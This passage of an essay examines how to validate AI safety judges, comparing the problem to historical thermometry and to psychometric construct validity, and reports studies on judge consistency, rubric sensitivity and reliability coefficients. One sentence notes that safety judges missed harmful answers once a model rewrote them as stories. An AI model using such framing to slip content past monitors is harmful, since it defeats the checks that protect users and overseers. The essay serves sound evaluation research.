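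His result was specific to air. The readings of a thermometer filled with a sulphur-based gas diverged from those of the air thermometer as the temperature rose, and at about 320 degrees they differed by almost three degrees. This was a problem for anyone who had hoped that gases could be trusted because they all expand alike.

The test was also slightly circular, because Regnault used mercury thermometers to find the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes outside the heated bulb. Chang argues that this was legitimate. The tubes held little air, so an error there hardly affected the result. More importantly, Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, so he didn't have to justify every step that produced them.

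The test ruled out the mercury thermometer as a general standard at high temperatures, at least until makers specified the glass. But as Granados Mateo (2026) points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, it did not prove that the air thermometer was right. If every reading r on every air thermometer were replaced with r²/100, the marks at 0 and 100 would stay where they were, but 50 would become 25. Two thermometers that agreed exactly before would still agree exactly. We therefore can't use comparability to distinguish an even scale from a badly distorted one if every instrument has the same distortion.

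Regnault was also lucky to get a clear result. Several types of thermometer could have passed the test while disagreeing with each other, or every type could have failed.

### A theory of temperature, and standards built in stages

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought in 1848 that physicists had solved the practical problem of measuring temperature as completely as anyone could wish. But in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* he pointed out that a rigorous standard still meant picking a particular gas at a particular pressure. He wanted a definition that did not depend on any substance.

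The definition he reached by 1854 uses an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q₁ at a high temperature T₁, turns some of it into work, and gives out the remaining heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂. Thomson defined the ratio of the two temperatures as the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

An engine running between boiling water and melting ice would give out about 273 units of heat for every 373 it took in. If the two temperatures are 100 degrees apart, they must be about 373 and 273 on the absolute scale.

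Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would follow the same scale. With James Joule, he estimated how far real gases such as air depart from an ideal gas by forcing them through a porous plug and measuring the slight change in temperature, which an ideal gas would not show. Measuring that change took a thermometer, so some circularity remained. But the thermometer's errors now affected only a small correction, which physicists could redo as their thermometers improved.

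Theory based on heat and work therefore gave a reason to think that air expands almost evenly, which comparability could not do. There is no similar theory for harm. The closest substitute is a measured outcome, such as money lost to fraud, but some harms have no such measure.

Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they have not fully justified, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. According to the NYU notes, the earliest standard for temperature was bodily sensation. The thermoscope came next, an instrument that shows which of two things is hotter but gives no numbers. Numerical thermometers followed, with freezing and boiling water as fixed points.

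The fixed points needed correcting too. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and found that the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam from boiling water was a steadier reference than the water itself, and later thermometers used the steam.

A thermoscope can overrule sensation even if people trusted it only because it agreed with sensation. Suppose someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same bowl of lukewarm water. The water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows the same level on both sides of the bowl, and the person has good reason to believe it. A new standard can correct the old one in particular cases, but it has to agree with the old one in most cases, or there would be no reason to think that it measures the same thing.

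Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that epistemic iteration also underlies measurements that depend on the senses, such as tests of smell. If so, it could apply to judgements of harm, with human raters in the role of the senses. Suppose raters approve a chatbot's answer about a painkiller, but an AI judge flags it because the dose is ten times too high. A pharmacist looks up the dose, and the raters agree that they missed the error. The judge has then rightly corrected the labels used to validate it. When a judge differs from the raters and nobody can find a reason, epistemic iteration gives no grounds for siding with the judge.

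Physicists also used agreement between very different instruments to extend the scale to high temperatures, where they had little else to rely on. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his scale put the melting point of copper at 4,587°F. Rival methods, based on effects such as the expansion of metals, gave values from about 1,450°F to 2,550°F. Chang argues that each rival was as poorly established as Wedgwood's method, and that their main strength was their rough agreement with each other. Physicists dropped Wedgwood's scale, and the accepted melting point of copper is now 1,984°F. The NYU notes treat this as a case of coherence guiding research without strictly justifying it.

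The philosopher Mariam Thalos rejects Chang's conclusion that measurement has no independent foundation. In *The Logic of Measurement*, Thalos (2023) separates the question of whether a quantity fits a given numerical scale from the question of whether a particular reading is accurate. Thalos argues that the answer to the first question does not depend on scientific theories of the quantity.

The distinction matters for harm scores whether or not one accepts that argument. Evaluators who score outputs from 1 to 5 assume that they can put all outputs in a single order, and those who average the scores also assume that the steps are equal. It isn't obvious that bad investment advice with a score of 4 is worse than a racial slur with a score of 3, or that the difference between them equals the difference between a 1 and a 2. Judges could agree perfectly on such scores without making the scale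 any more meaningful.

### The same answers in other languages and other words

Regnault's test carries over to AI judges quite directly. An evaluator changes something that should not matter, such as the language of an answer, and checks whether the verdict stays the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested six judges this way. They took 89 questions from AIRBench-2024, a public safety benchmark, and added variations, for instance with other names and places, for a total of about 350. Of these, 300 concerned regulated advice and automated decisions, and 56 concerned violence and similar harms. GPT-4o-mini answered them all. The researchers then machine-translated every exchange from English into five other languages, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each answer about regulated advice and automated decisions in ten ways.

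The table gives each judge's agreement with itself on whether an answer was safe, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with raw agreement in brackets:

| Judge | Advice, six languages | Advice, paraphrases | Violence, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.34 (78%) | 0.80 (95%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.65 (85%) | 0.76 (94%) |
| Command-A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.08 (98%) | 0.37 (95%) |
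| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.49 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.63 (98%) | 0.75 (95%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | undefined (100%) | 0.13 (99%) | 0.50 (85%) |

Every judge with a defined alpha was more consistent across languages on violence than on advice. Command-A's raw agreement on advice was nearly perfect, but its alpha was close to zero because it gave almost everything the same label and its few exceptions did not carry over between languages. GPT-4o-mini was judging its own answers, so its steady verdicts may partly reflect a bias towards its own work.

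The higher figures for violence may be largely due to refusals. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused requests involving violence or gave a standard safety message, and refusals are easy to recognise in any language. The six judges had an alpha of 0.90 on whether an English answer to one of these requests was a refusal, compared with 0.60 on whether it was safe. The higher figures are therefore weaker evidence that judges can assess violent answers consistently.

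Not all the inconsistency on advice is due to errors by the judges, either. The ten paraphrases were meant to include one more assertive version and one more hedged version. If an answer changes from "this stock may do well" to "this stock will do well", a good judge could reasonably change its verdict. Nobody systematically checked that the rewritten answers were equally safe, so some of the comparisons may have been, in Regnault's terms, between thermometers in different baths.

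Two types of thermometer can each be fairly consistent and still disagree, and comparability gives no way to choose between them. Regnault avoided this problem, but Claude Haiku 4.5 illustrates it. Measured by alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, it was the most consistent judge on advice, across languages and across paraphrases. Yet it marked most of that advice unsafe, while the other judges passed most of it.

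The principle of single value is also less secure for harm than for temperature. If informed people can reasonably call an answer either harmful or harmless, two judges can disagree about it without either being wrong. The test works better when the rubric uses a question with one right answer, such as whether an output breaks a particular written policy.

### The same rubric in different words

The wording of a rubric shouldn't affect a judge's verdict, much as the glass in a mercury thermometer shouldn't affect its reading. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether this holds, using records of what AI agents had done. Each judge read a record together with a written safety policy and answered "safe" or "unsafe".

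The researchers had a language model rewrite the policy without changing its meaning. It rearranged sentences, swapped phrases such as "must not" for "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if three human annotators all agreed that it preserved six features, including the scope of the policy and its exceptions. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing has changed, so the researchers also ran identical prompts three times and subtracted that rate:

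extra changes = changes after rewording − changes on an identical rerun

They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe".

| Judge | Identical rerun | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
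| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions caused the most extra changes for three of the judges: 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. For Gemini 3 Flash, rearranging sentences caused more, at 10.4%. The paper's summary gives 9.1% as the maximum, but its results table includes the higher figure. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the test, showed no extra changes.

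Switching to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes went in the expected direction. Harmless rewording had a much smaller effect. These figures, from Weng and colleagues, don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". They also criticise GPT-5.6-sol because 31% of its changes under equivalent wording occurred on clear cases. Since rewording produced no more changes than a rerun did, those changes look like ordinary random variation.

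A few percent can still matter when two models have similar scores, and a good result under one policy may not hold under another. Of the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra changes under the main policy and the most under a second one. Similarly, mercury thermometers agreed well with each other up to 100 degrees but disagreed more above that.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a larger effect from a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, given 12 versions of its instructions (four designs, each in three wordings). The judge rated answers from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench. It rated 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful with one version of the instructions and 37.5% with another. Changing only the surface wording within one design moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

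Most of this variation came from copyright, where the measured rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. People disagree about how much paraphrase of a protected text is too much. One set of wordings was also stricter under all four designs, and no annotators had confirmed that the versions were equivalent, so some of the variation may reflect real differences in meaning. Zhang had no human labels and could not say which version was right.

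The ranking of the models was more stable than their percentages. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate with all 12 versions, while models with similar rates, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed order. In this experiment the judge worked more like a thermoscope than a thermometer. It could show that one model was clearly worse than another, but each model's percentage depended heavily on the instructions.

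### A thermometer stuck at one reading

A thermometer stuck at 50 gives the same reading in any glass and on every rerun, and it agrees perfectly with every other thermometer stuck at 50. Zhang's experiment contains a similar result, in which the judge's harassment rate was zero for all 12 versions. Consistency alone cannot show whether none of the answers was harassing or the judge would have missed harassment however bad it was.

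*A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses the stuck thermometer to argue that a judge needs two scores. Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the scores would be a mistake because both of these useless judges would get 0.5, the same as a judge that tossed a coin.

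The two scores are independent, so even a perfectly consistent judge may have no sensitivity. But adjusting a judge's threshold trades one score against the other, because a judge that reacts to smaller differences catches more real changes and also raises more false alarms. The researchers therefore compared the judges at settings where each had an invariance of at least 0.90. The averages given earlier, 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity, come from these settings, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes they should have detected.

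The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for instance from older men to all adults, and others made it more certain, such as by deleting a "may". Three people labelled 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was which, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect. Judges noticed 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "most", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

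Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, at 0.561. Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7 Flash tied for the highest invariance, at 0.979, but had the lowest sensitivity, at 0.093 and 0.168. The trade-off between the two measures partly explains this, but a developer who picked a judge for invariance alone would have chosen one of the two least sensitive.

These figures are about scientific overclaiming, not harm, and judges may well be better at detecting a dangerous instruction than a missing "may". But the two tasks overlap. In the invented example of the woman with $40,000, much of the harm comes from how confidently the chatbot recommends the stock.

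In a related experiment, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the answers the same but reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The judge's verdict should also have reversed, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases in the run with Gemma and 32.2% in the run with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested followed a change of policy much more reliably, so not all judges neglect the rubric.

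Checking a judge against existing human or benchmark labels doesn't always reveal that it is insensitive. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well a simple program could reproduce the labels in four public datasets that record which of two answers is better. The program used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and matched between 54.7% and 67.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Guessing would match 50%.

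RewardBench, one of the four, tried to stop judges from succeeding by simply choosing longer answers, but it overcorrected, and the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time. These effects are modest, and a judge that matched 90% of the labels would have to be using more than length. But when two judges differ by a few points on such a dataset, a preference for shorter answers could explain the difference.

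Testing a harm judge for sensitivity requires a known contrast, a pair of cases built to differ in harmfulness. For example, two answers could be identical except that one tells an adult to take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, the usual limit, and the other says no more than 14 grams, which can destroy the liver. A judge that gives both answers the same score has failed the test, even if it gives that score in six languages and under every wording of the rubric.

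To build the pair, the evaluator needs to know only which answer is worse, which takes much less outside knowledge than a full set of labels. People who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 can often agree on which of two answers is worse. Regnault had similar knowledge, because anyone could tell that a bath over a furnace was getting hotter. The main weakness is that the pairs cover only some kinds of error, so a judge that detects a changed dose may still fail to detect a missing warning.

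## Psychological tests and convergent validity

Unlike physicists, who eventually found a theory that defined temperature without reference to any particular thermometer, psychologists have no theory that defines intelligence, anxiety or honesty independently of particular tests. In the 1950s they worked out rules for deciding what a test measures without such a theory. These rules carry over well to AI judges because people infer harmfulness, like intelligence, from scores and cannot observe it directly.

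### Age, teachers and the Binet scale

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their first intelligence scale in 1905. Later versions grouped short tasks by age, and a child's results gave a "mental age". No independent measure of intelligence existed, so psychologists checked the tests against two rough expectations. Older children should do better than younger ones, and pupils whom teachers considered bright should do better than their classmates.

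*The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale and Some Results* (1915) described an American version of the scale based on tests of about 1,000 children. Terman, Lyman and colleagues moved tasks between age levels and changed the pass marks until the median mental age at each age matched the median actual age. The match was not evidence that the scale measured intelligence, because they had adjusted the scale to produce it, much as a thermometer maker sets the reading in steam to 100.

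Teachers' judgments were a more independent check. The intelligence quotient, or IQ (mental age relative to actual age), correlated 0.48 with teachers' estimates of intelligence and 0.45 with their ratings of school work, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. In some comparisons, the IQ and the teacher's rating were two steps apart on a five-step scale for about one child in ten, for example "very inferior" by IQ but "average" according to the teacher. Terman and colleagues studied these cases and concluded that they could explain practically all of them "without questioning the validity of the intelligence test". They found that teachers had mostly forgotten to allow for age, so a twelve-year-old who coped with work meant for ten-year-olds was rated average.

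That explanation is plausible, but the procedure favoured the test. When the test and the teachers disagreed, the researchers looked for the teachers' mistakes. But they cited the same teachers' estimates in support of the test on other questions, such as whether girls really scored slightly higher than boys. They report no similar study of the children on whom test and teacher agreed, so any mistake common to both would have gone unnoticed.

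Terman and colleagues chose tasks in a circular way. They divided the children of each age by IQ and kept a task only if the high-IQ group passed it much more often than the low-IQ group. Since the IQs came from the same scale, this showed that results on the tasks were correlated, but not that the tasks measured intelligence. They acknowledged that a task chosen this way "stands or falls with the scale as a whole".

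Later psychologists could check a new test against an established one. Under one proposal from the 1950s, a new test that predicted scores on an older test could inherit the evidence already collected for it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, reply that this is safe only when the two tests correlate so highly that neither has much consistent variation of its own. Suppose a new test correlates 0.85 with the Stanford revision, which correlates 0.48 with teachers' estimates. If r₁ and r₂ are the two known correlations, the third can lie anywhere in the range

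r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

which here runs from about −0.05 to 0.87. The extremes are unlikely, but only a fresh comparison with teachers can rule them out. An evaluator who validates a cheap AI judge against an expensive one, because the expensive one once agreed with people, is relying on the same inference.

Cronbach and Meehl write that the Binet scale survived because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements. Yet by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists believed the test. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to how people came to trust thermometers over the sense of touch, and consider both legitimate. But thermometers had support beyond their agreement with touch. For instance, they gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. An AI judge would need similar support before we could trust its scores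 over people's labels.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate and assume to affect test performance. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the construct, and this question arises whenever no available criterion is fully adequate.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that the criterion used to validate a test is often no better than the test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who count the dots when copying a certain figure are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate,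 the researcher can conclude that they share a common factor, but has no reason yet to treat the psychiatrist as right. Human labels of harm can have the same weakness, for instance if a labeller reacts to one alarming word in a sensible answer.

Cronbach and Meehl replace the single criterion with a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The test is supported when predictions from the network come true. Their example is a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety, which they support with several results that would not be convincing alone. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders score highest on average. Scores have almost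 no correlation with social class or career aims, so the test is unlikely to be measuring academic ambition instead.

A network for harm scores could start from the invented case of the 63-year-old woman whom a chatbot advised to put her savings into one stock. The score should fall if the chatbot adds a clear warning, or if the woman is a millionaire who wants to risk $500. It should hardly change if the chatbot gives the same advice in a ruder tone. Across many users, those who receive higher-scoring answers should go on to lose more money. An evaluator can test the first three predictions without gold labels, although they rely on judgements about which version is worse.

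When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the failure doesn't show which. A developer who always blames the theory can protect any test. Cronbach and Meehl allow a developer to change the theory, but they require new data to test the revision, so that the change isn't just an excuse fitted to the old results.

People also have to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean physical assault and another includes repressed hostility, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test is valid. Two evaluators could similarly disagree about whether harm includes an adult's freely chosen financial risk.

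Many psychologists adopted the term, but Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used such networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Several successful predictions can still mislead if the same method produced all the scores. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire score for honesty reflects both the person's honesty and how they tend to answer questionnaires. If questionnaire scores for honesty and courtesy correlate, the traits may go together, or some people may give themselves high marks for everything.

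To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The researcher then arranges the correlations between every pair of scores in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix can provide evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and of discriminant validity, meaning that a measure does not merely track something else.

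In the example below, an AI judge and a group of people score the same answers for harmfulness and for rudeness. The figures are invented. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself.

| | Judge: harmfulness | Judge: rudeness | People: harmfulness | People: rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmfulness | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: rudeness | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
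| People: harmfulness | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| People: rudeness | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading such a table:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate well above zero. Here the correlations are 0.45 for harmfulness and 0.50 for rudeness, so both traits pass. This is the evidence for convergent validity.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.40 and 0.35. Both traits pass, though harmfulness only just.
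3. They should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. People's scores pass, because 0.45 and 0.50 are both above 0.30. The judge's scores fail, because both are well below 0.75.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this takes at least three traits, since two traits give only one correlation per method.

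The 0.45 is evidence in the judge's favour, because it would be close to zero if the judge's harm scores had nothing to do with what people call harm. It would also be a respectable result in psychology. Some of the best data Campbell and Fiske found came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists who had lived and worked in teams for six days. For the four traits with the best record, the correlations between the trainees' self-ratings and their teammates' ratings of them were only 0.31 to 0.46.

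The 0.75 correlation undermines the claim that the judge is measuring harm in particular, because the judge's harm scores correlate more strongly with its own rudeness scores than with people's harm scores. Among answers the judge rates equally rude, the correlation between its harm scores and those people give drops to about 0.25. Such a judge would tend to score a polite investment scam too low and a pharmacist's blunt but correct warning too high. It would also tend to rank a curt but safe model as more harmful than a charming but dangerous one.

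People's scores suggest that rude answers really are somewhat more harmful, but their harm and rudeness scores have a correlation of only 0.30, which is lower than the judge's. Noise in the scores doesn't explain the gap, since correcting for it gives about 0.83 for the judge and 0.38 for people. Without the people's scores, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the judge's correlation came from a real connection between harm and rudeness or from a bias in the judge.

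Campbell and Fiske use the term "method variance" for the part of a score that comes from the measurement method. When two measures share this variance, their correlation rises whether or not they measure the same trait. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described one form of method variance, the halo effect, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices.

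Campbell and Fiske found in almost every data set they examined that measuring different traits by the same method raised the correlations between them. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Their ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, while their ratings of a trait correlated with the word-association test for that trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Someone who saw only the correlations between ratings might have concluded that courtesy and honesty were closely related.

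The Stanford study allows a partial check of the same kind. Teachers rated their pupils' social status as well as their intelligence. Their intelligence estimates correlated 0.55 with their status ratings but only 0.48 with IQ, so the estimates fail the third criterion. IQ also correlated 0.40 with status, so a halo effect may not explain all of the 0.55 correlation.

A test can also fail for lack of discriminant validity even if its parts agree with each other. The best-known case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with each other, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of ordinary mental ability. These results gave little reason to believe that social intelligence is separate from ordinary mental ability.

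How much method variance two scores share depends partly on how they are collected. Popularity and expansiveness ratings correlated 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another when the same observers rated both in one task, but 0.47 and 0.32 when the scores came from separate tasks. Anthropic's audit judge, which scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, is closer to the single-task arrangement. Scoring each dimension in a separate run might reduce any halo effect, but the same model would still do the scoring.

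The matrix is easier to interpret when the methods are very different. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity at opposite ends of one continuum, where reliability is agreement between nearly identical methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Comparing a judge's ratings with those from a rerun is at the reliability end, and comparing them with ratings from a reworded rubric is a little further along. Comparing them with ratings from another company's judge is further still, but the two judges were probably trained on much of the same text. Comparisons with human ratings and measured outcomes are closest to the validity end.

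Even a good matrix shows only relative validity, meaning that two measures of one trait have something in common beyond what their methods share. It cannot show that a measure is distinct from everything else. A harm score could pass the test against rudeness, for example, and still not be distinct from how controversial the topic is. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernise the method, notes that later statistical versions often fail to produce a solution or to separate traits clearly from methods.

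### Self-reports, AI judges and people across 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used three methods to measure the same five traits of language models. The first was a questionnaire with 300 items about the model's own behaviour, such as whether it adds unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave it to 25 models from 17 developers and repeated each item 30 times. The answers to the 240 agree-or-disagree items fell into five groups, which are the five traits.

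For the other two methods, each model answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, giving 2,500 samples of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the samples for the five traits, except that no judge rated models from its own company. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the samples on the same statements. Contreras then averaged the scores for each model and correlated them across the 25 models:

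| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses doubtful requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
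| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

For responsiveness, the AI judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the models' questionnaire answers about themselves, while people's ratings hardly correlated with those answers. An evaluator without the human ratings would have taken the 0.53 as evidence of convergent validity.

Shared method variance would explain this. The questionnaire answers and the judges' ratings both come from language models trained in broadly similar ways to be helpful assistants. The models may have learned a common idea of what a responsive assistant sounds like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. In that case the two methods are not independent, and their agreement partly reflects that common idea.

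Contreras calls the result "suggestive, not established", which seems right. It appears in only one of five traits. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, uncorrected for testing several traits. People's ratings were also noisier, although correcting for noise raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. For guardedness, the trait closest to safety, the judges agreed well with people but not at all with the self-reports.

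Answer length is a more concrete example of a feature that could create shared method variance. The AI judges' verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with the average number of words in a model's answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If two judges both treat length as verbosity, they will agree that a long answer is verbose even if every sentence in it is useful.

But the contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The reliability of people's verbosity ratings was only 0.31, and correcting for that noise by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives about 0.79. With less noisy ratings, people might have followed word count almost as closely as the judges did. Length also doesn't explain the result for responsiveness. When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-reports and judges rose from 0.53 to 0.67, so the usual corrections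 for a judge's preference for long answers would not have removed that result.

The self-reports also did not converge with each other. The questionnaire included both agree-or-disagree statements and questions about what the model would do in a scenario. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Yet the agree-or-disagree items for each trait had an internal consistency of at least 0.93, which most psychologists would call excellent.

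### What a reliability coefficient describes

Internal consistency is a measure of how well the items of a test go together. It needs no gold labels and only one round of testing, so evaluators have begun to report it for AI judges that mark answers against a checklist. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that it may reveal very little about the judge. For yes/no items, the usual coefficient is KR-20:

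KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of checklist lines, pⱼ is the share of answers that get a "yes" on line j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. Suppose a checklist has ten lines and half of the answers get a "yes" on each. The sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the ten lines is then 2.5. If the total scores have a variance of 5, KR-20 is 0.56. If all the answers are equally good and their totals differ only by chance, the variance is also about 2.5 and KR-20 is about zero, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

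Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions by including or omitting ten specific claims, so the correct verdict on each claim was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained and gave usable verdicts for 180 answers. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same, so the mediocre figure mostly reflected the set of answers, not the judge's reliability.

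The near-identical values are partly a coincidence. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts, almost always because it marked a claim as present when it wasn't. If those errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged about 0.47. Instead, they clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised KR-20 again. A judge's mistakes can therefore increase its apparent reliability if they are consistent enough.

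In simulations with a fixed error rate, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. The experiment used one judge on an easy task, but KR-20's dependence on this variation follows from its formula. In a test of harm, a mediocre judge could therefore get a higher coefficient on a mixture of flat refusals and detailed bomb instructions than an excellent judge would get on uniformly mild answers.

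Zhu recommends reporting the coefficient next to its value for correct verdicts, along with the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection. That comparison value and the error rates require gold labels for at least a subset. Without labels, an evaluator can still learn something about the judge by testing whether its verdicts change when its instructions are reworded.

### Validity as a causal relation

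In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlations with other measures are not part of this definition. Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists should study the process by which an attribute affects the score, instead of how the attribute relates to other attributes, as they had been doing.

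The objection applies to AI judges. Suppose every harmful answer in a test set is long and every harmless one is short. The output of a program that counts words would correlate almost perfectly with human labels of harm, and with the scores of any good judge. But if someone made one of the long answers harmless without changing its length, the word count would stay the same. The program is therefore not a valid measure of harm under the causal definition, and a correlation on that test set would not reveal this.

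Defenders of construct validity can reply that knowing the definition of validity isn't enough to recognise it. Researchers can rarely observe a cause directly, so they have to infer it from evidence, including patterns of correlation. The multitrait-multimethod matrix can provide evidence against rival causes, such as a halo effect. Construct validation has always included other ways to study what causes a score. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, and they considered a retest after an experimental change more powerful than a simple retest.

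Such experiments are easier to run on AI judges than on people. A psychologist cannot raise a child's intelligence by a known amount and retest the child the same day, but an evaluator can run a judge on a known contrast, such as the two paracetamol doses, in seconds. The judge may still give the larger dose a higher harm score because the number is unusual rather than because the dose is dangerous, so the evaluator also needs to test harmless edits with equally unusual numbers.

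A causal link can also hold in one setting and fail in another. Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Valid for What?*, doubts that a causal account can make validity independent of the context in which people use an instrument. This doubt fits the case of the safety judges that missed more harmful answers after a model had rewritten them as stories. Harmful content affected their verdicts, but less when it was written as a story.

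Borsboom and colleagues' other condition, that the attribute exists, may be harder to meet. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. "Harm" may lack that legitimacy as a single quantity, since it is hard to rank bad investment advice against a racial slur. According to Campbell and Fiske, one possible reason two methods fail to agree is that the supposed trait is not one thing. An evaluator who suspects this could replace the overall harm score with separate scores for financial loss, injury and offence, and check each against people's ratings in its own matrix.

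## Medical tests with no gold standard

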